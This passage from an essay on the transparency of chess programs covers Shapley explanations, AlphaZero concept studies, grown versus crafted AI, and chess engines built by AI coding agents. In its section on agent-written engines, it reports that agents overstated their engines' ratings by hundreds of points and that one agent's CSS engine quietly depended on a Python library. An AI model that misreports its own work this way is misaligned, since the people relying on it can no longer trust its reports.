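### Dividing a score among the pieces

Another approach ignores a program's internal workings and asks how much each piece contributes to the score. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, does this with Shapley values. The method removes pieces in many combinations, has the program score each resulting position, and averages the effects. It first converts a score $s$, in hundredths of a pawn, into White's probability of winning:

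$$p(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.00368\,s}}$$

In Spinnato's simplest example, White has two rooks against Black's queen, and the position is level. The kings always stay on the board.

| Pieces besides the kings | White's winning probability |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Rook on e4 | 98.3% |
| Rook on e3 | 98.0% |
| Queen | 1.7% |
| Rook on e4 and queen | 27.7% |
| Rook on e3 and queen | 28.3% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
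| Both rooks and queen | 50% |

Three pieces can go onto the board in six orders. The queen comes first in two of them and lowers White's probability by 48.3 points. It comes second in two more and lowers it by 70.6 or 69.7 points, depending on which rook is already there. In the last two orders it comes third and lowers it by 49.7 points. The average is about −56, and the same calculation gives +28 for each rook. These values cancel out, so White's probability stays at 50 percent.

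These values account for the whole score, unlike the piece values that Stockfish prints for its network, but they are harder to interpret. Removing the queen from the actual position would raise White's probability by 49.7 points, not 56, because the Shapley value also reflects positions where one or both rooks are missing. Spinnato warns that many of these positions could never arise from the game.

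Some of the results could still help a player. In one position, a white pawn counts in Black's favor because it blocks checkmates that White would otherwise have in several of the altered positions. In another, a player could notice from the numbers that a bishop pins the black queen. But the method can't assign a value to a king, and in one of Spinnato's examples the best move is a king move.

The number of combinations also doubles with each added piece. Spinnato puts the practical limit at roughly 14 pieces besides the kings, which allow 16,384 combinations and take about five minutes to compute. The starting position has 30 such pieces and allows more than a billion combinations.

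Spinnato applied the method to Stockfish 17.1 and Leela. In a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, both programs scored the position in White's favor, but Stockfish valued a white rook well above the black queen, while Leela gave the two about equal importance. The method would work just as well on the classical Stockfish, whose built-in table divides a score among concepts rather than pieces. It therefore gives a learned player a kind of explanation that a hand-coded one doesn't supply by design.

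### What players learn from the programs

People might learn from a program even if they can't describe how it works. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero that people lacked. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they treat a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. They compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on human games, and concluded that AlphaZero encodes some knowledge that doesn't appear in human play.

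*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on Lichess, summarizes the experiment. Schut and colleagues looked for positions where AlphaZero and an earlier version rated 75 Elo lower chose different moves. They extracted concepts from these positions and kept those that seemed new and teachable. The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have been among the world's best players.

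Each of the four grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, with the main line and a few alternatives, and finally tried new positions involving the same concepts. Each saw 36 to 48 positions in total, and all four did better on the last set than on the first.

The study had no control group, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, but they may also have become used to the test or realized that the expected answer was often a surprising move. With so few positions per person, the last set could also have been easier by chance. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. If that group had improved as much, the particular concepts would not have been the cause.

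The Lichess post gives a different reason for doubt, because a grandmaster who misses one of AlphaZero's moves may understand the concept behind it but lack AlphaZero's calculation. In one position, a human would naturally have played a bishop to e3, but AlphaZero played it to g5 to provoke a pawn move to h6. Grandmasters know the idea of provoking a weakness. The hard part is calculating that, several moves later, White is better with the pawn on h6 and much worse with it on h7.

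Even a clear improvement would not show what the grandmasters had learned. They saw examples of the concept but no definition, so Grünke's doubt about studying AlphaZero's games applies here too. To test whether they had learned the concept that Schut and colleagues found in the network, an experimenter could ask them which new positions contain it.

Das and Chernova (2020) took nearly the opposite approach in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*. They generated reasons for moves automatically from a chess engine's evaluation and gave them to players over several days. The players improved significantly compared with two baselines, which is better evidence that the explanations themselves helped. The study also shows a practical use for an evaluation with named terms, since those terms can supply the words for such reasons and a network's score has none.

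Like the Island Game study, however, this one measured how well people played, not whether they could predict the program's choices. A move may improve king safety, but the search may have chosen it because every alternative loses a piece.

The two studies don't show which kind of program teaches people more, because they used different players, positions and forms of instruction, and only one had a comparison group. Matthew Sadler, the grandmaster who co-wrote the book on AlphaZero's games, thinks strong players have more to gain from learned evaluations. In an interview for The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2022), Sadler says that many of the old Stockfish evaluation's initial judgments were wrong and that the search corrected them. Leela's network, by contrast, plays at about the level of an International Master without looking ahead, and Sadler would want to learn from that. Stockfish's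 readable evaluation may contain less that is new to a grandmaster.

Sadler is also unimpressed by automatic explanations. DecodeChess, a service that turns Stockfish's analysis into sentences, produces an occasional excellent insight among about fifty irrelevant ones. He prefers to have engines play many games from the same position and to work out from the results what matters, such as whether to exchange queens. This method works equally well for hand-coded and learned programs because it uses only their moves.

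Some players go further and try to guess what a program would choose. Peter Heine Nielsen, who helped the world champion Magnus Carlsen prepare for matches, told Sadler that the team had come up with one idea by reasoning that AlphaZero favoured something similar. Sadler had never seen AlphaZero play it. If such guesses were usually right, they would show some understanding of AlphaZero itself and not only of chess. Nobody outside DeepMind can check them against AlphaZero, but anyone could test similar guesses about Leela.

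## Does it matter who or what wrote the program?

Who or what wrote a program affects its transparency only indirectly. A reader can follow two programs equally well if they are the same line for line, whoever or whatever wrote them. But people who write a program usually leave comments and records, from which a reader can learn some things that the code doesn't show.

In 2026, AI agents wrote complete chess programs rule by rule, so a program can now consist of readable rules that no person chose.

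### Reasons, records and people to ask

The argument for caring who or what wrote a program is that human programmers have reasons for their choices. Someone decided that weak squares around the king should add to Stockfish's danger count, and the code has a comment about it. The project's public history shows who made each later change, and a reader with questions can ask the developers. The people who train a network can say almost nothing about a single weight, except that it resulted from training that reduced the error.

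Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe modern AIs as "grown, not crafted" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. Engineers understand the process that adjusts the weights, but not how the finished weights produce the AI's behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these engineers to a biologist who can read every letter of a person's DNA but can't tell how that person will behave. In traditional software, by contrast, a programmer put each part in place and can usually explain it.

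Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had already objected to this kind of view in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They call neural networks white boxes because researchers can easily read and change every number in them, which nobody can do with a brain. The work on Leela supports both sides. Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activity for a single square and measured the effect, which nobody could do with a grandmaster. But they needed the experiment because they could not have learned how the network looks ahead by reading its weights.

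"Grown" and "crafted" describe how a system was made, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry that nobody understands the result. Grown systems are usually also the ones nobody understands, so we have to separate the two properties to find out whether origin matters by itself.

### Two identical programs

Suppose a programmer spends a year writing an evaluation function, and a computer arrives at exactly the same text by generating code at random and keeping whatever wins games. Both copies give 48 units for a rook on an open file and use the same names for their terms. A reader who doesn't know which copy is which can calculate the same scores from either and find the same bugs. Any test based on what a reader can do with the code must therefore rate the copies equally. The human-written programs in Bashir and colleagues' experiment got higher LINT scores than the machine-written ones, but those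 programs had different texts.

Such a coincidence is extremely unlikely for a long program, but it only has to be possible, because the argument is about what transparency consists of.

One reply is that a system includes more than its code. The programmer's copy comes with notebooks and a person who remembers writing it, and the computer's copy has neither. This difference matters for explaining how a part got there, but not for explaining what it does. The comment "counts weak squares around the king" is true of both copies, and anyone can check it against the code. The comment "added after we lost to a rook sacrifice" is true of only the programmer's copy, and nothing in the code can confirm it.

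A player asking about a move mostly needs to know what the program's parts do. A developer who wants to change the program has more use for its history, because a line that looks pointless may prevent a failure that only its author remembers. MYCIN's rules had this problem because their authors left out the reasons for them.

However, counting the records as part of the system has the odd consequence that losing the notebooks makes the program less transparent without changing the program itself. It is simpler to treat records as something a particular reader has. A reader with the code and the notebooks can know more than a reader with only the code, so a comparison has to state which reader it is about. Learned programs can come with records too, such as their training games and intermediate copies of the network.

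*Functions* (1973), by the philosopher Larry Wright, proposes that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there, so a part can have a function without a designer. A heart is for pumping blood because hearts exist as a result of pumping blood. Likewise, if training strengthened a group of units because they helped the network detect forks, then detecting forks is their function. It is difficult to find out what learned units are for, whereas the author of a hand-written rule can often just tell us its purpose.

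### Changes that stay because they win games

Stockfish's developers can't always tell us why a rule works, however, because they accept changes on the basis of results. The new version plays the old one, and the testing system keeps a running total of the evidence:

$$\mathrm{LLR}=\sum_i \log\frac{p(x_i\mid H_1)}{p(x_i\mid H_0)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the result of the $i$-th pair of games, $H_1$ is the hypothesis that the change gains a small amount, such as 2 Elo, and $H_0$ is that it gains nothing. If the developers accept a 5 percent risk of passing a useless change and the same risk of rejecting a good one, the test ends when the total reaches $\log(0.95/0.05)\approx 2.94$ or falls to −2.94. A change normally has to pass in games with about ten seconds per side, then in games with about a minute per side.

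The formula does not include the author's reason for a change. For example, a developer might add a bonus for advanced knights because they think these knights restrict the opponent. The bonus may win games only because another term undervalued knights. If so, it would still pass the test, but the developer's comment in the code would explain it incorrectly.

The same practice also helps readers of the code. Developers regularly propose deleting a rule, and they delete it if tests show no meaningful loss of strength. This can remove a rule that has a convincing comment but no measurable benefit.

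Language models now propose changes to Stockfish as well. In *YATT*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess, Matovic quotes the programmer Jost Triller on an experiment in which language models wrote roughly 500 proposals. A few passed the short test, and one later passed the long test. Triller read some of the changes and found the reasoning behind them "quite reasonable".

A change can have a reasonable argument behind it and pass a test even if the argument is wrong. If none of the 500 changes had affected playing strength, and each test had wrongly accepted 5 percent of the changes it was given, about 25 would have passed the first test and about one would have passed both. Triller screened the changes on another system first, which makes a fluke less likely. But the code and the argument would look the same whether a change helped or passed by chance, and this is equally true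 of changes that people propose.

### Unreadable code by people, readable rules by machines

A human author doesn't guarantee readable code. In 2005 Oscar Toledo won a prize in the International Obfuscated C Code Contest for a chess program of less than two kilobytes, written to be as hard to read as possible. He later published a book that explains the code.

A hand-coded program of superhuman strength could also be unreadable. If someone deleted the comments from Stockfish 11 and replaced every name with random letters, the program would have the same human authors and play at the same strength. But a reader would have to rediscover which number was the bonus for an open file, and the program would lose most of its transparency advantage over a learned one.

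Machines can also learn readable rules. In inductive logic programming, a program receives examples and counterexamples of a concept, plus some background facts, and looks for logical rules that fit them. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2022) starts from seven patterns, including forks, pins and skewers, that a 1992 system called PAL had learned this way. Each pattern is a rule that describes a situation and suggests a move. The rule for giving check, for example, applies when a piece can move to a square from which it attacks the enemy king.

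They measured how far a rule's suggestions fell short of a chess engine's choices:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\left(e_{p,1}+\frac{e_{p,2}}{\log_2 3}+\frac{e_{p,3}}{2}\right)$$

$D$ is the rule's divergence, $n$ is the number of positions to which the rule applies, and $e_{p,1}$, $e_{p,2}$ and $e_{p,3}$ are the errors of its first, second and third suggestions in position $p$. An error is the difference between the engine's scores for its own best move and for the suggestion. Later suggestions count for less, and if the rule makes fewer than three, the missing terms are zero. With Stockfish 14 scoring the moves, random legal moves had a divergence of 328 and the seven rules ranged from 339 to 748, so all seven did worse than chance. Five of them did better than chance when the engine was Maia, a network that imitates human players, set to a beginner's level.

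The first result may make the rules look worse than they are. The random moves came from all 325,830 test positions, while the fork rule applied to only 32 percent of them, and a poor move may do more damage when a fork is possible. Krishnan and Martens also gave forced checkmates an arbitrary large score, which could inflate some averages. Still, nothing suggests that these rules play well. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) learned further rules from 1,297 moves by beginners. These rules imitated beginners better than random moves did, but the researchers left it to future work to test whether people understand them.

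People did much to make these rules readable. They supplied the vocabulary of pieces, threats and lines, and PAL's user had to label examples to steer it towards each concept. Meep was also readable because people had chosen its features. It was much stronger, winning 13 of 15 games against International Masters, according to Silver and colleagues.

### Chess programs written by AI agents

*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) studies 34 chess engines that two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, built in 17 programming languages. Acher told the agents to build an engine and improve its rating, but left the choice of methods to them. An audit of 374 follow-up prompts found none in which Acher named an algorithm or a chess feature on his own initiative.

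Nearly all of these engines have a written evaluation. A keyword scan found signs of a neural network in only one, and that may be a false match because the engine's files include the source code of other chess programs. The best engine, written in Java, was rated about 2096 (± 132 points) in matches against opponents of known strength. The next best, in Rust, reached 1989. That is the level of a good club player, but the sessions ended when progress stalled, and Acher never set the agents a superhuman target.

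The agents' code uses familiar ideas. Before scoring a position, a chess program usually plays out the pending captures, a step called quiescence search. Acher and Jézéquel extracted 26 versions of this step from the agents' code and found the same five-part structure in all of them. Nineteen of the versions use "stand pat", a term from a public wiki on chess programming. A chess programmer could recognize much of the code without knowing that an AI had written it.

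The same author can produce a readable and an unreadable version of the same program, as Claude Code did with a chess engine. It wrote about 7,400 lines of Python, which then generated a 5.6-megabyte chess program in Brainfuck, a programming language with eight commands and no variables. Looking up one square of the board takes about 20 kilobytes of that program. A reader with only the Brainfuck output lacks the names and structure of the Python code and has to work from millions of symbols for moving along a tape and changing the numbers on it.

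These engines also let us test the argument about records. Logs of the agents' work survive for most of them, so a reader can look up what an agent was trying to do when it added a rule. For seven engines, however, the software compressed the main logs before anyone saved them. The code of one of these, a Rust engine rated about 1841, is still as readable as before, but nobody can look up the full history of its development.

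Asking a program's author is not always reliable either. The agent that wrote an engine in assembly language put its rating at 2481, while Acher and Jézéquel measured 1403. Most agents overestimated their engines by hundreds of points, partly because they typically played only 10 to 30 games against each opponent. If two equal engines play 20 games without draws, the margin of error is about 150 points either way. With so few games, an agent could easily keep a useless change and record a confident reason for it.

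Reading the code can also reveal something its author didn't mention. Acher asked Codex for an engine in CSS, a language for styling web pages. In the early drafts, CSS only displayed the board. An existing Python library handled the rules and generated the moves, as the lines that loaded it showed.

Stronger programs by AI agents combine written and learned parts. *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) presents an engine that Claude wrote in about a week under Hogarth's direction. Hogarth estimated its strength at about 3200 on a widely used rating list for engines, which is almost certainly superhuman. Claude wrote the code, including the search, in a little over 1,800 lines, but the evaluation is a neural network with about 394,000 weights, trained on the engine's games against itself.

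Hogarth set goals such as "make it stronger" and ran the tests. Claude suggested most of the technical choices, including the network. When another forum member asked to see the conversation, Hogarth declined because it was messy and contained personal information, so the full record exists but other readers can't use it. A later version, Onyx, comes with a log of experiments, so readers know more about how it was developed, though its network is not necessarily easier to understand.

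*Rexigon chess* describes a less ambitious engine, Rexigon, which silentshark built with AI tools. Its simpler evaluation uses an existing set of tables that assign a value to each piece on each square. Another forum member put the engine's rating at 2400. A reader can look up any value in the tables, but neither silentshark nor the AI chose the numbers.

The table shows where these examples fall. The ratings come from different scales, so they are only a rough guide.

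| | Readable | Hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Written as rules | Stockfish's classical evaluation (superhuman with search); AI-written Java engine (about 2100) | Stockfish 11 with scrambled names (superhuman); Brainfuck engine (about 580, by the agent's estimate) |
| Learned | Meep (beat International Masters); logic rules for tactics (beginner level) | Networks of AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish (superhuman with search); Sable's network (about 3200 with search) |

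The readable learned group is the only one without a superhuman example, though nothing in principle rules one out. A programmer could keep all the named terms of Stockfish's classical evaluation and set every number by training. With a good search, the result would probably be superhuman and about as readable as the original. It would be a borderline case of a learned system, however, because people would have chosen the terms.

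### Can a network be explained in the same sense as other programs?

In *What Is Interpretability?* (2021), Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argue that neural networks can be explained, because four established philosophical accounts of scientific explanation apply to them as they do to anything else. On one of these accounts, an explanation is a valid argument from a general law and some particular facts to the thing we want explained. When a network scores a position, its weights and arithmetic serve as the law, the position supplies the facts, and the score follows from them. A score from Stockfish's classical evaluation has an explanation of the same form, and none of the four accounts depends on who made the system.

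A more complicated system needs a longer explanation, which is harder to understand. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher hold that the longer explanation is still an explanation, and that understanding it is a separate matter that depends on the reader. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. By this definition, the weighted sum of thirteen chess terms that Pálsson and Björnsson fitted to Stockfish's network would be an interpretation, though only an approximate one.

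One objection is that this makes explanations too easy to get. Any program that always gives the same output for the same input has an explanation, including Stockfish with scrambled names, so being explainable can't help us choose between two programs. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher could accept this and say that programs differ in how easily people understand their explanations, which is what most people asking about transparency care about.

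A deeper objection is that deducing a result doesn't always explain it. In a standard philosophical example, someone deduces a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the flagpole is that tall. An account based on causes avoids this mistake, and the network's calculation does cause its score, but a list of every cause doesn't show which ones made the difference. With the classical evaluation, a reader can see that the score would fall without the passed pawn, and roughly by how much. With the network, the reader has to remove the pawn and rerun the calculation, and still doesn't learn a rule for the next position.

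### Is there a double standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people expect more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. A judge can't inspect the brain processes behind a ruling, and people's accounts of their own reasons are often unreliable. We still generally accept explanations in terms of beliefs and aims. Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithms should give such explanations too, and that some demands to see their inner workings ask for more than is necessary or helpful.

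Their charge concerns people and algorithms, but part of it also applies to two kinds of program. Critics of neural networks complain that nobody can say why a weight has the value it does. Nobody can say exactly why Stockfish 11 gives 48 units for a rook on an open file, either, except that the number did well in tests. Nor can anyone follow the full search of either Stockfish or Leela. Anyone who counts these things against Leela should also count them against Stockfish.

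We apply the same standard to both programs when we ask the same question about each, even if we can answer it for only one. Preferring the classical evaluation because we can see what went into a score, for example, is not a double standard.

Explanations in terms of aims would also hide this difference. A commentator can say that Stockfish or Leela gave up a pawn to attack the king, and a player may need nothing more, but someone who has to repair the program does need more. In a 2022 reply to the double-standard argument, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend stricter demands on algorithms in some settings, such as automated transport. Knowing that Leela's network seemed to overvalue safety helped Sandmann and colleagues, but to correct this they had to change the activity in one of the network's layers.
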